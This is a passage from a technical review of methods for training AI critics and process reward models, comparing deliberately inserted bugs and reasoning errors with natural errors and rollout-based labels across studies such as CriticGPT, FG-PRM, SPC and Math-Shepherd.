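A 69% interval extends about one standard error each way. The more usual 95% interval is about twice as wide, or roughly 58% to 67% for the first row. All three 95% intervals stay above 50%.

On inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, a much larger lead than it had on natural bugs. People had already caught every bug in the natural set, which gives a human reviewer a better chance of matching the critic there, so the smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean that the critic transferred badly.

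Preference ratings also reflect more than whether a critique finds the bug. The human reviewers took a median of about fifty minutes each but still made fewer comments than the models. After reading the human critiques, the team thought brevity explained more of the preference gap than unfamiliarity with particular libraries or the difficulty of the bugs. Length also matters in the comparison with ChatGPT. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than production ChatGPT on natural bugs, although more of its claims were true.

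Testing a critic on bugs that people have caught doesn't measure how well it finds bugs they overlook. To get closer to measuring this, the team ran CriticGPT on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check, second raters who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

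The 24% covers only the "flawless" answers in which the critic reported a problem, so some of the gap between 24% and 6% could come from which answers the critic flagged. Some could also come from reviewers accepting false criticism, since OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug. The experiment is still encouraging, because a critic trained mostly on tampered Python drew attention to natural errors that a first reader had missed, mostly in tasks other than coding.

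### Where inserted and natural bugs differed

The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones in the test set, and human reviewers were less likely to cover them fully. This is partly because contractors had to insert bugs that a critic missed, while the natural bugs were ones a rater had noticed without a critic.

CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. The team found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Training a critic this way can therefore make it less likely to mention a common natural mistake if contractors seldom thought to insert it. The paper lists the mismatch between inserted and natural errors as a key limitation.

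The other persistent problem was that critics reported bugs that didn't exist. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT but far more often than people, and the team described its remaining rate as "still quite high". Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also invented more. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a later paper on automated code review, treats this tradeoff as established. People who worked from CriticGPT's draft deleted many of its comments. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own and were more comprehensive than those of people working alone.

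The least favourable result came from competition programming, where a test suite decides which solution is right. The team sampled ChatGPT many times on hard problems to get pairs with one passing and one failing solution. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to pick the passing one without running the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The failing solutions contained natural errors, and this was the only test that did not depend on anyone's opinion of a critique. However, it used an early critic without the search procedure, and the team suspected that a single critique could not make up for the many samples used to find such deceptive solutions.

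### Rare bugs and false alarms

The main test sets of inserted and natural bugs contained only code with a known bug. In practice, people also run critics on working code, where every reported bug is a false alarm. These false alarms matter more when bugs are rarer.

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) cites a ratio of roughly one buggy function in 2,000 for real repositories. At that ratio, a detector that catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 1% of sound functions will raise about 22 false alarms for every real bug it finds, so only about 4% of its warnings will be right. The problem would be smaller in model-written code, which probably contains many more bugs.

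Jingxuan He and colleagues trained models much smaller than GPT-4 to detect simple slips, such as using the wrong variable or the wrong operator. They used simple rules to insert about 150,000 bugs of each type. The real bugs were programmers' mistakes that others had later corrected on GitHub, and only 626 wrong variables and 872 wrong operators were available for training. The team tested every detector on real bugs among a realistic amount of correct code. In the table, precision is the share of warnings that were right, and recall is the share of bugs that the detector flagged.

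| Training data | Wrong variable: precision / recall | Wrong operator: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 3.4% / 35.4% | 9.7% / 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% / 0% | 47.7% / 25.9% |
| Inserted bugs, then more inserted bugs among mostly sound code | 35.6% / 6.3% | 26.9% / 5.9% |
| Inserted bugs, then real bugs among mostly sound code | 64.8% / 13.7% | 52.3% / 44.0% |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison of inserted and real bugs, because the second stage of training differs only in where its bugs came from. Real bugs gave higher precision and recall for both types of bug. But there were too few of them to train on alone, and the detector trained only on them never reported a wrong variable. Mixing real and inserted bugs in one training stage also worked poorly, apparently because the inserted bugs far outnumbered the real ones.

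This suggests training a critic first on inserted bugs and then on a small set of natural errors, which CriticGPT's designers did not test. It also suggests that a critic's training needs to include plenty of correct code if users are to trust its warnings. It is uncertain how far either lesson applies to large language models that write critiques, since they have already learned a great deal about code before critique training.

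### Letting models insert the bugs

As a next step, McAleese's team proposed training models to insert the bugs. They expected this to produce errors closer to those the assistant makes, and it would avoid paying a person for each one.

Models do not insert realistic bugs by default. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) gives examples from a collection of bugs inserted by GPT-4, including a comment that said "Here is the bug" and a variable whose value mentioned introducing a bug. An evaluator could score well on such code by searching for the word "bug". The researchers instead fine-tuned a model on human-written programs to produce only the change that turns a correct version into a faulty one. McAleese's team checked their human-inserted bugs for easy clues by training classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small classifiers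 struggled, so the contractors probably left no easy clues.

Reinforcement learning can make the bugs a model inserts less like real mistakes. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model to both insert and fix bugs. They rewarded it for inserting bugs that made tests fail and that it could fix on some attempts but not all. The reward did not depend on whether a bug resembled one that a programmer or a model would make by accident. The model's repairs improved at first and later got worse on more realistic bugs.

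To correct the drift, Choi and colleagues used a set of 900 reference bugs. They gave the model extra reward for inserting bugs like these, and also trained it to fix the reference bugs. They then varied the source of the reference bugs and measured the share of bugs that the model fixed on 127 new tasks.

| Reference bugs | Bugs inserted by annotators | Natural errors, Qwen 7B | Natural errors, gpt-oss-20b |
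|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| From people only | 67.5% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| From models only | 65.4% | 13.4% | 17.3% |
| Mixed | 65.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

One task is worth about 0.8 points, so some of these gaps amount to two or three programs, but the broad pattern is still informative. References from people gave the best results on inserted bugs but did little for natural model errors, on which the mixed set did best. Even 50 reference bugs helped. The natural errors were much harder to fix, probably because a model that fails a task may have misunderstood the whole task, whereas an annotator had made only a few small edits to a correct program.

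These results measure repair, which is a different skill from finding bugs. The repair model was told that the program was faulty and which tests had failed, but a critic may get neither piece of information. The warning about realism still applies to critics. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes another form of the same weakness, in which a model simply told to insert bugs made superficial one-line changes.

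In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) collected bugs that coding agents introduced by accident rather than inserting bugs deliberately. They asked agents to add a feature to an existing project and kept the cases where the agents broke existing tests, so no human reader was needed to find the errors. Repair models trained on 1,200 such bugs outperformed models trained on 3,000 from other datasets by 2%. The method seems well suited to training critics too, although tests can only expose the faults they were written to catch.

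### Later critics

Running the program is another way to get labels for code without human ranking. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used simple rules to make one change to each of many short correct programs, such as swapping a comparison or shifting an index by one. This produced 7,358 bugs that each caused at least one hidden test to fail. A model then had to call each program correct or give an input on which it went wrong, and the researchers checked the input by running both the changed program and the original on it.

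The reward was 0.3 for calling any program correct, even a faulty one, and $r$ for an input that exposed a real bug. If the model thinks it has a probability $q$ of finding such an input, reporting a bug pays only when

$$q\,r > 0.3$$

The model gets no reward for a false alarm, which discourages guessing. Half of the training programs were correct, to keep the model from calling everything buggy. The 337 bugs in the held-out code test came from the same rules as the training bugs, so that test cannot show whether the model can also find natural errors.

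*Sphinx* (2026) gets its training comments from real changes to software projects. A model writes its own version of a change from a description of its purpose, and the review comments come from comparing this version with the code the project accepted. The flaws in the model's version are closer to natural errors than deliberately inserted bugs are. But a difference from the accepted code is not always a fault, because a problem can have more than one correct solution.

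*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained a code reviewer on weaknesses that a model had inserted, then tested it on natural ones. The reviewer found the weaknesses from 23 of 172 held-out security advisories, compared with 10 after ordinary supervised training and 7 without training.

Tests on inserted bugs alone can greatly overstate how well a model reviews real code. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five general-purpose models on both synthetic samples and real pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The best model's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.85 on the synthetic samples and 0.07 on the real ones. The real changes were about 20 times as long and often spread over several files, so the origin of the bugs may explain little of the drop.

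OpenAI later built a code reviewer that had to work on real pull requests from the start. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for deployment. The new reviewer can search the whole project and run code. Its designers preferred to miss some bugs rather than raise many false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They consider a comment worthwhile only if the expected saving from a correct finding exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm.

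By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of these comments led the author to change the code. Comments on pull requests written by people led to a change 53% of the time. These rates are rough signs of usefulness and don't measure accuracy, because an author can change code in response to a mistaken comment. Trębacz and colleagues did not disclose whether they trained the reviewer on inserted bugs, so its success is not evidence for or against training on such bugs.

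## Errors inserted into reasoning steps, and whether training on them transfers

Most steps in a maths solution have no equivalent of the test suite that can confirm an inserted bug breaks a program. People who insert errors into these steps instead reason that the original step was right, so a new step that contradicts it must be wrong. Labelling errors this way takes almost no effort, but an evaluator trained on them may not find natural errors, and experiments so far have had mixed results.

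### From a correct step to a wrong one

To insert an error, a developer starts with a solution to a problem in which every step is correct. The developer picks a step and rewrites it to contain a chosen type of error, such as an arithmetic slip or a misread condition, then labels that step "wrong" and the steps before it "correct". Untouched solutions supply more correct steps.

The developer must also decide what to do with the steps after the inserted error. In the correct shirt solution, 25% of 40 is 10, 40 minus 10 is 30, and 30 plus 5 is 35. Suppose an inserter changes only the first 10 to an 8. If the other lines stay the same, the second line no longer matches the first, and an evaluator can notice the mismatch without working out 25% of 40. A solver that really made this mistake would usually carry the 8 forward. The inserter can do the same and recompute the later results (32, then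 37), but then it needs a rule for labelling steps that follow correctly from a false one. Cutting the solution off at the changed step avoids both problems, and it suits an evaluator that only has to find the first error.

The label is right only if the original solution is correct and the change makes the step false. A rule that alters the result of a correct sum always makes the step false. A model told to write a subtle error may instead produce a step that is unusual but still true.

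### Rules

Fixed rules are the easiest way to insert errors. *Deductive Beam Search* (2024) trains its verifier on steps corrupted by rules that swap numbers or whole steps.

Rules can also imitate particular mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) looked at the mistakes two small models made in four-digit multiplication, then wrote six rules to reproduce them. The most common rule for addition steps changes a column total of 9 to 10, or 10 to 9, which adds a false carry or drops a real one. For example, a false carry changes the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 from 96,252 to 106,252. The other rules change one or two digits or add a small random number to the result.

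This works because arithmetic errors have a simple form. But it would be hard to write a rule that inserts the kind of error GPT-4 made in the two-bag probability problem from PRM800K, where it miscounted the favourable outcomes.

### A prompted model with a list of error types

A language model can do the rewriting for errors like that. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, sorted mistakes in mathematical reasoning into six types: contradicting the problem, contradicting an earlier step, ignoring an instruction, calculating incorrectly, stating a false fact, and inventing a fact that nobody could check.

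Their method uses two prompts. With the first, a model judges whether a step has room for a given type of error, since a line of pure arithmetic, for example, has no place for a false fact. The second gives the model the problem, the correct steps so far, instructions for that type of error and two examples, and the model writes a wrong next step. Llama-3-70B wrote the errors. The team started from 700 solutions each from GSM8K and MATH and produced 12,000 training examples per collection, spread evenly over the six types.

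FG-PRM is a set of six PRMs, one for each type. Let $r_{t,i}$ be the probability, according to the PRM for type $t$, that step $i$ is free of that type of error. A solution with $L$ steps then gets the score

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{6} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log r_{t,i}$$

The sum falls sharply if any one of the six PRMs gives a step a very low score, but barely changes if all six score the step highly.

The main test was best-of-64 on solutions written by Llama-3-70B. The table gives the results for evaluators built on Llama-3-8B.

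| Evaluator | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no evaluator | none | 88% | 48% |
| One PRM, human step labels | 700 per collection | 90% | 53% |
| One PRM, rollout labels from Math-Shepherd | 12,000 in total | 91% | 53% |
| One PRM, inserted errors labelled only as wrong | 12,000 per collection | 90% | 54% |
| FG-PRM, inserted errors labelled by type | 12,000 per collection | 93% | 58% |

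FG-PRM beat the PRM trained on human labels by 3 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH, but it had about 17 times as many training examples. The fourth row is a better test of the inserted errors themselves, because it leaves out their types. A single PRM trained on the same errors did no better than the human-labelled PRM on GSM8K and only one point better on MATH.

Most of FG-PRM's advantage therefore came from using the error types, and apparently from using a separate model for each. When Li and colleagues trained one model to recognize all six types, it reached 54% on MATH and tended to answer "no error" because most steps contained none. Using six models isn't enough by itself, since six ORMs, one for each type, scored only 53%.

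To test directly whether FG-PRM finds natural errors, the team had ChatGPT solve MATH problems, and five researchers in language processing marked the type of error in each step. They collected 50 solutions for each type of error. On steps that contradicted the problem, FG-PRM had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.526, compared with 0.394 for a PRM trained on human labels. The baseline was at a disadvantage because its labels did not distinguish between types of error.

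On inserted errors of the same type, FG-PRM's F1 was 0.488, so it did no worse on natural errors. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team chose natural solutions that each contained the error in question. FG-PRM did worse than prompted ChatGPT and Claude at finding false or invented facts, probably because those larger models contain more factual knowledge. Even on errors inserted by its own method, FG-PRM averaged 0.499 over the six types, slightly below ChatGPT's 0.513.

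### A generator trained against the critic

A fixed prompt keeps producing the same kinds of error after the evaluator has learned to catch them. *SPC* (self-play critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore also trains the model that inserts the errors. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the "sneaky generator", picks one of five error types and rewrites a correct step. A second copy, the critic, reads the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, then writes a short critique that ends in a verdict. If the critic catches the error, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

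A generator could win this game by writing a step that is still correct. To prevent this, the team had a solver continue the solution several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. They counted the rewritten step as wrong only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step reached the right answer and none from the rewritten step did. SPC's error labels therefore depend on rollouts as well as on how the errors were constructed.

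Against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen solver, only 21.5% of the untrained generator's rewrites passed the check, rising to 33.6% after two rounds of training. Some rejected rewrites may have been harmless, and others may have been real errors from which the solver recovered. When the team trained a generator without using failed rewrites as negative examples, its success rate fell to 12.1%.

Chen and colleagues trained SPC's generator and critic on data from PRM800K, which has human step labels, before self-play began, although they present SPC as a way to avoid manual step labels. They trained the generator on 13,000 pairs of correct and incorrect steps, and the critic on 21,800 critiques, which they kept only if the verdict matched the human label. Self-play then added 6,400 training samples for the critic in the first round and 6,800 in the second.

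The team tested the critic on natural errors from three human-labelled collections: ProcessBench, the test part of PRM800K, and DeltaBench, which contains long reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek's R1. They drew equal numbers of correct and wrong steps and had the critic judge one step at a time. Each figure below is the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps, so guessing would score 50%. These figures aren't comparable with ProcessBench F1.

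| Evaluator | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 69.7% | 73.6% | 58.5% |
| Small reasoning model distilled from R1, prompted | 75.2% | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| SPC before self-play | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
| SPC after two rounds | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |

SPC beat the PRM trained on human labels on all three collections, but this doesn't show that inserted errors are better than human labels. SPC also used human labels, started from a different Qwen model and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Comparing SPC before and after self-play is fairer, since both versions share a base model and the same human labels. Self-play added 4.8 to 6.9 points. However, it also introduced reinforcement learning, and the paper includes no critic trained with reinforcement learning on the human-labelled steps alone, so some of the gain may come from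 the training method.

The critic's gain on DeltaBench came entirely from fewer false alarms. After self-play, it accepted 68.2% of the correct steps, up from 45.9%, but caught only 52.8% of the wrong ones, down from 64.0%. On PRM800K it improved on both kinds of step, though again more on the correct ones (from 67.8% to 74.8%) than on the wrong ones (from 74.2% to 76.9%).

The generator and critic also had to be well matched. After the first round, the generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on data from that pairing lowered the critic's ProcessBench accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The team then paired the same generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on that data produced the final score of 77.7%.

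### A solver that has to correct itself

Neither FG-PRM nor SPC cleanly measures how much worse an evaluator performs on natural errors than on inserted ones. Wu and colleagues measured this drop directly, but for a solver that corrects its own work, not for a separate critic.

They used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and two tasks, four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. For each task, they trained one version of a model only on correct worked solutions and a second version on data in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They computed the loss only on the admission and the correction, so that the model would learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

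To test this second version, they gave it a solution that stopped right after its first error and had it continue. They counted the error as recognized if the model's next step acknowledged the mistake, and as corrected if a right step then followed. The inserted errors came from the same rules as in training. The natural errors came from the version trained only on correct solutions, not from the tested model itself.

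Models usually recognized a much smaller share of natural errors than of inserted ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of inserted errors but 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3's recognition rate fell from 83% to 20%. The exception was Qwen2.5 on multiplication, where it recognized 100% of inserted errors and 78% of natural ones. However, it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct an error, it repeated the same wrong step.

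The training therefore did little to improve final answers. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points for every model. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3.

For multiplication, the team also checked how well their rules matched the models' natural errors. They took 100 faulty solutions from each model, found the first wrong step in each, and applied their rules 10,000 times to corrupt the correct version of that step. Depending on the model, this reproduced between 95.3% and 99.0% of the errors exactly at least once. It reproduced 99.0% for gemma-3, which lost most of its ability to recognize errors. The team didn't measure this for Sudoku, so the drop from 94% to 8% might partly reflect less realistic errors.

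Wu and colleagues suspected that checking a multiplication step might be as hard as doing it, so they added Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one. Recognition fell on Sudoku too, so the difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation. Sampling the model's answers more randomly didn't help much. Giving the admission and correction more weight when training Qwen2.5 on multiplication didn't help much either.

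The results suggest a risk for separate critics but don't show how well one would perform. A solver that takes 7 × 8 to be 54 will probably get 54 again when it checks its own work, while a critic with different training may get 56. The models tested were also very small. However, the test ignored false alarms, so the 94% recognition rate on inserted errors may overstate how well the method works even on those errors.

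### Inserted errors against human labels in summaries

The clearest comparison of inserted errors with human labels for training a separate evaluator comes from an older task, summarization. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) trained small models to decide whether a news summary is faithful to its article. They kept the base model the same and varied the training data.

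One synthetic set came from rules that swapped names, numbers and pronouns or added a "not". For the other, a model paraphrased the reference summaries, and the researchers took its tenth-best paraphrase, which is more likely than the best one to contain an error. These errors should be more realistic, since the model makes them by accident while paraphrasing. The researchers treated any information that appeared only in the paraphrase as false. The human-labelled set was far smaller, with 2,000 summaries on which annotators had highlighted the unsupported words.

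The summaries came from XSum, which compresses a BBC article into one sentence, and CNN/Daily Mail, whose summaries stay closer to the article's wording. The researchers built a separate synthetic set for each source but had human training labels only for XSum. The table gives accuracy on natural errors, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries so that guessing scores 50%. The ranges cover three evaluator designs.

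| Training data | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 examples made by rules | 50.9–53.6% | 72.3–76.7% |
| 40,000 examples from low-ranked paraphrases | 51.6–54.2% | 64.4–72.1% |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | 65.6–78.7% | 55.9% (best design) |

On XSum, the evaluators trained on synthetic errors were hardly better than guessing, even though they scored above 94% on held-out synthetic errors. Training on two thousand human labels worked far better than training on twenty times as many synthetic ones. Using the highlighted words gave the best result, but even labels for whole summaries gave 65.6%.

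The order reversed on CNN/Daily Mail, where the synthetic errors worked reasonably well and the human labels from XSum barely helped. Human labels on natural errors are therefore better only if they come from similar material.

Goyal and Durrett attribute this to the types of error. They read samples of summaries and found that 60% of the errors a leading summarizer made on XSum added information that wasn't in the article. Errors in CNN/Daily Mail summaries mostly garbled events that were in the article. Neither synthetic set had a similar mix.

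Errors in XSum's reference summaries may also account for part of the failure. Both synthetic methods treat these summaries as correct, but Goyal and Durrett cite earlier work that found unsupported content in about 75% of them. Many of the "correct" training examples were therefore probably wrong, which violates the first assumption behind labels by construction. Making the inserted errors more realistic wouldn't fix this.

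Training on human labels did transfer from one summarizer to another. For four summarizers trained on XSum, the researchers compared an evaluator whose training data included the target summarizer's errors with one trained only on other summarizers' errors. Their scores differed by at most 2.7 points, and the evaluator trained without the target's errors did slightly better in three of the four cases.

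### Wrong tool calls

Inserting errors also suits agents that use software tools, because a correct sequence of tool calls is often on record. In *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator is given a task's history and two possible next actions, and has to pick the better one. The researchers inserted wrong actions into correct sequences from two collections of tasks, GTA and ToolTalk, and trained two evaluators on the result, one with supervised training and the other with reinforcement learning.

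Both evaluators improved by more than 22% in relative terms on GTA, but on ToolTalk the supervised evaluator got slightly worse and the other improved only marginally. The wrong actions in the test were natural errors that a model had proposed at one step of an otherwise correct sequence. Three language models had confirmed that the recorded action was better.

The starting point for the 22% gain is unclear. It must be lower than the 84.7% that the evaluator with reinforcement learning scored on GTA in the paper's main results, because a 22% relative gain on that score would exceed 100%. The main evaluators had also trained only on two other collections, so some of the gain on GTA could come from seeing GTA's tools during training, regardless of the quality of the inserted errors. The experiment has no evaluator trained on human labels. ToolPRMBench concludes that the value of inserted errors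 depends strongly on the task, which fits the split between XSum and CNN/Daily Mail.

### Exact labels from planning rules

For some problems, a program can check every step, so the labels don't depend on trusting the original solution or the rewrite. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) used planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They wrote each puzzle in a formal language that defines the legal moves and the goal.

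Their program starts at the opening position and tries several random moves, some of them illegal. A planner that always finds a shortest solution then helps to put each move into one of five classes:

| Move | Label |
|---|---|
| Not allowed by the rules | 0 |
| Allowed, but the goal is now out of reach | 0.25 |
| Allowed, but the best plan from here returns to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
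| Part of a shortest solution | 1 |

In Sokoban, for example, pushing a box into an unmarked corner gets a label of 0.25, because the box can never come out. After labelling the random moves, the program makes the best move and repeats the procedure from the new position. It turns each move into a sentence so that a PRM can process it. The dataset has 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems in 11 kinds of puzzle.

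Except for the lowest class, these labels describe how useful a move is, not whether a statement is true. They resemble rollout labels in this way, but the planner computes them exactly and without a completer.

Pisano and Navigli added this puzzle data to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, and report that the resulting PRMs performed better in mathematics and especially outside it. The wrong moves in the puzzles are random rather than modelled on a model's mistakes, so errors needn't be realistic to be useful as an addition. The result doesn't show that the puzzles could replace the maths data, which contained natural errors, because PRMs were trained on both.

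### Why training on inserted errors can fail

Unnatural wording is the most obvious possible cause of poor transfer. When Wu and colleagues prompted language models to insert errors, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made implausible ones. An evaluator can learn to detect these clues instead of the errors, as with the inserted bugs that came with a comment identifying them.

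But wording can't explain the multiplication results, because the rules could reproduce almost all of the models' errors digit for digit. In summarization, training on errors a model made while paraphrasing transferred no better than training on crude swaps of names and numbers. Removing the clues is therefore worth doing but isn't enough.

Another possible cause is the clean context around an inserted error, though two tests give some evidence against it. An inserted error goes into a flawless solution, while a solver may go wrong after several clumsy or confused steps. In Wu and colleagues' test, both the inserted and the natural error were the first in their solution, so only correct steps came before either. The two contexts should be nearly identical in multiplication, because the method largely fixes what each step looks like, yet gemma-3's recognition still fell from 83% to 20%. The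 ToolTalk test also placed natural errors after correct histories, and inserted errors brought little or no benefit there.

Clean context should matter even less on ProcessBench, where the task is only to find the first wrong step. It could matter in long reasoning traces, where a solver makes mistakes, notices some of them and backtracks. SPC caught fewer errors in such traces after self-play, which fits this explanation, but none of these studies varied the context while keeping the error the same.

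The evidence that the mix of error types matters is better. When Wu and colleagues inserted only rule-breaking moves in Sudoku, the solver didn't learn to correct itself. It learned to do so only after they also inserted moves that didn't follow from the current position. Removing any one of FG-PRM's six PRMs lowered its score on MATH by 2 to 5 points, with the largest loss for calculation errors. In code, CriticGPT had similarly learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

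The multiplication results also fit this pattern. The rules gave the exact natural error a probability above 15% in 70% of cases for Qwen2.5 but only 30% for gemma-3, and Qwen2.5 kept far more of its ability to recognize errors. However, this compares only two models, and the Qwen model specializes in mathematics, so it may have been better at checking anyway.

Wu and colleagues favour a fourth explanation, that natural errors depend on the context and on the solver. Their rules corrupted steps at random, and the solver could probably have done most of those steps correctly itself, so it could recognize the error by comparing its own answer with the corrupted one. A natural error occurs where the solver's own calculation goes wrong, so the same comparison doesn't reveal it. The solver also tends to repeat its mistake right after acknowledging it, which supports this explanation.

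It also shows a limit of the match between inserted and natural errors. The team measured how often the rules would produce the solver's error when corrupting that step, but not how often training included the steps where the solver tends to fail. They tried more complex ways of choosing which steps to corrupt, without success, but didn't train on the solver's actual errors.

This explanation should apply less to a critic that makes different mistakes from the solver. It also can't explain the failure on XSum, where the evaluator was a separate model. The mix of errors and the faulty references are more likely causes. Within summarization, training on one system's natural errors worked well for judging another system, so those errors can't be entirely specific to the system that made them.

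The existing evidence rules out wording and clean context as full explanations for the multiplication results, but it can't separate the effect of the mix of error types from that of the solver's blind spots. A fairly simple experiment could, because a program can check every step in multiplication and Sudoku. Researchers could collect a solver's natural errors, label them automatically, and train one model on those and another on inserted errors of the same types in the same proportions. If the model trained on natural errors still did better, the mix of types couldn't be the reason. Testing a separate critic in the same way would show how much of the problem is specific to self-correction.

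## Labels estimated from sampled continuations

Solvers make plenty of natural errors, but nobody has marked where they are. If a problem has a known answer, these errors can be located without a human reader by sampling continuations from each step. The resulting rollout labels measure how often those continuations reach the known answer, which can differ from whether the step is correct.

### Labelling every step

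*Math-Shepherd* set out the basic procedure in December 2023:

1. Sample solutions to a problem with a known answer and split each one into steps.
2. Give a completer the problem and the solution up to step $t$, and have it write $n$ continuations, each ending in a final answer.
3. Compare these answers with the known one and count the successes, $c_t$.
4. Turn the count into a soft or a hard label.
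5. Do the same for the next step.

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{c_t}{n}, \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of their generators. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They used a 7-billion-parameter completer to generate eight continuations from each step. For convenience, they trained the PRM on hard labels, which let them use ordinary language-model training to teach it to predict one of two special words.

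At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations to label.

### Searching for the first error

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the number of continuations needed by looking only for the first error. Their method, OmegaPRM, takes a solution with a wrong final answer and samples continuations from its midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the search moves to the first half. The search repeats this until one step remains.

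Binary search can find the first wrong step without testing every step. Suppose an eight-step solution first goes wrong at step 7, and each test samples eight continuations. Some continuations from step 4 and some from step 6 reach the correct answer, but none from step 7 do, so the search labels step 7 as the first error. These three tests take 24 continuations, while testing all eight steps would take 64. For a solution with $M$ steps and $n$ continuations per test, the number of continuations grows with $n \log_2 M$ instead of $nM$.

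Binary search for the first error assumes that some sampled continuation reaches the correct answer from every point before the error, and that none does from any point after it. If the first error is at step 3 but the completer recovers from it when the search tests step 4, the search moves to the second half of the solution and never tests step 3.

OmegaPRM also reuses its continuations. Those that end in a wrong answer become new solutions to search, which gives the procedure a tree of partial solutions for each problem. To choose the next one, it scores each stored continuation by

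$$Q = a^{\,1 - c/n} \; b^{\,\ell/L}$$

where $c/n$ is the success rate at the point where the continuation started and $\ell$ is its length in tokens. Luo's team set $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. A 500-token failure scores 0.83 if seven of the eight continuations from that point succeeded, but 0.49 if only one did. The method therefore prefers mistakes that the model usually avoids, much as PRM800K's collectors preferred convincing wrong answers. A second term favours points that the search has visited less often.

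With up to 100 searches per problem, this method produced about 75 times as many labels as labelling every step on the same computing budget. The team trained on 1.5 million of them, a random tenth. They aimed to split each solution into 16 pieces of similar length rather than by line, so a "step" could be any run of text.

Luo and colleagues also compared soft and hard labels. On a small test set built from MATH problems, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, and one trained on hard labels 63.3%. Wang and colleagues had found no substantial difference.

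### What the count estimates

Both methods estimate the same quantity, the chance that the completer reaches the right answer from this point:

$$v_t = \Pr(\text{right final answer} \mid p,\, s_{1:t},\, \text{completer})$$

In reinforcement learning, $v_t$ is called a value. As the number of continuations grows, $c_t/n$ approaches $v_t$, but $v_t$ can be high after an incorrect step and low after a correct one.

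*Athena* illustrates this with the problem of finding the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continued from there and got a wrong answer. A strong completer found that these factors would not give whole numbers, replaced them with 19 and 7, and reached the right answer, 205.

A completer can reach the right answer without correcting the mistake. In the flawed shirt solution, the second line incorrectly gives 40 minus 8 as 30, but a completer that continues from 30 and adds 5 for shipping gets the right answer, so $v_2$ is close to 1. After the last step, nothing is left to continue, so the rollout label is the outcome label.

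Value can still be more useful than correctness for some purposes, such as choosing which of several unfinished solutions to continue based on which is most likely to succeed. But finding the first false statement depends on whether each step is correct, so for that task any difference between value and correctness becomes label noise.

### How often the hard label is wrong

If a single continuation succeeds with probability $v$, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-v)^n$. The hard label therefore marks the step correct with probability

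$$1 - (1 - v)^n$$

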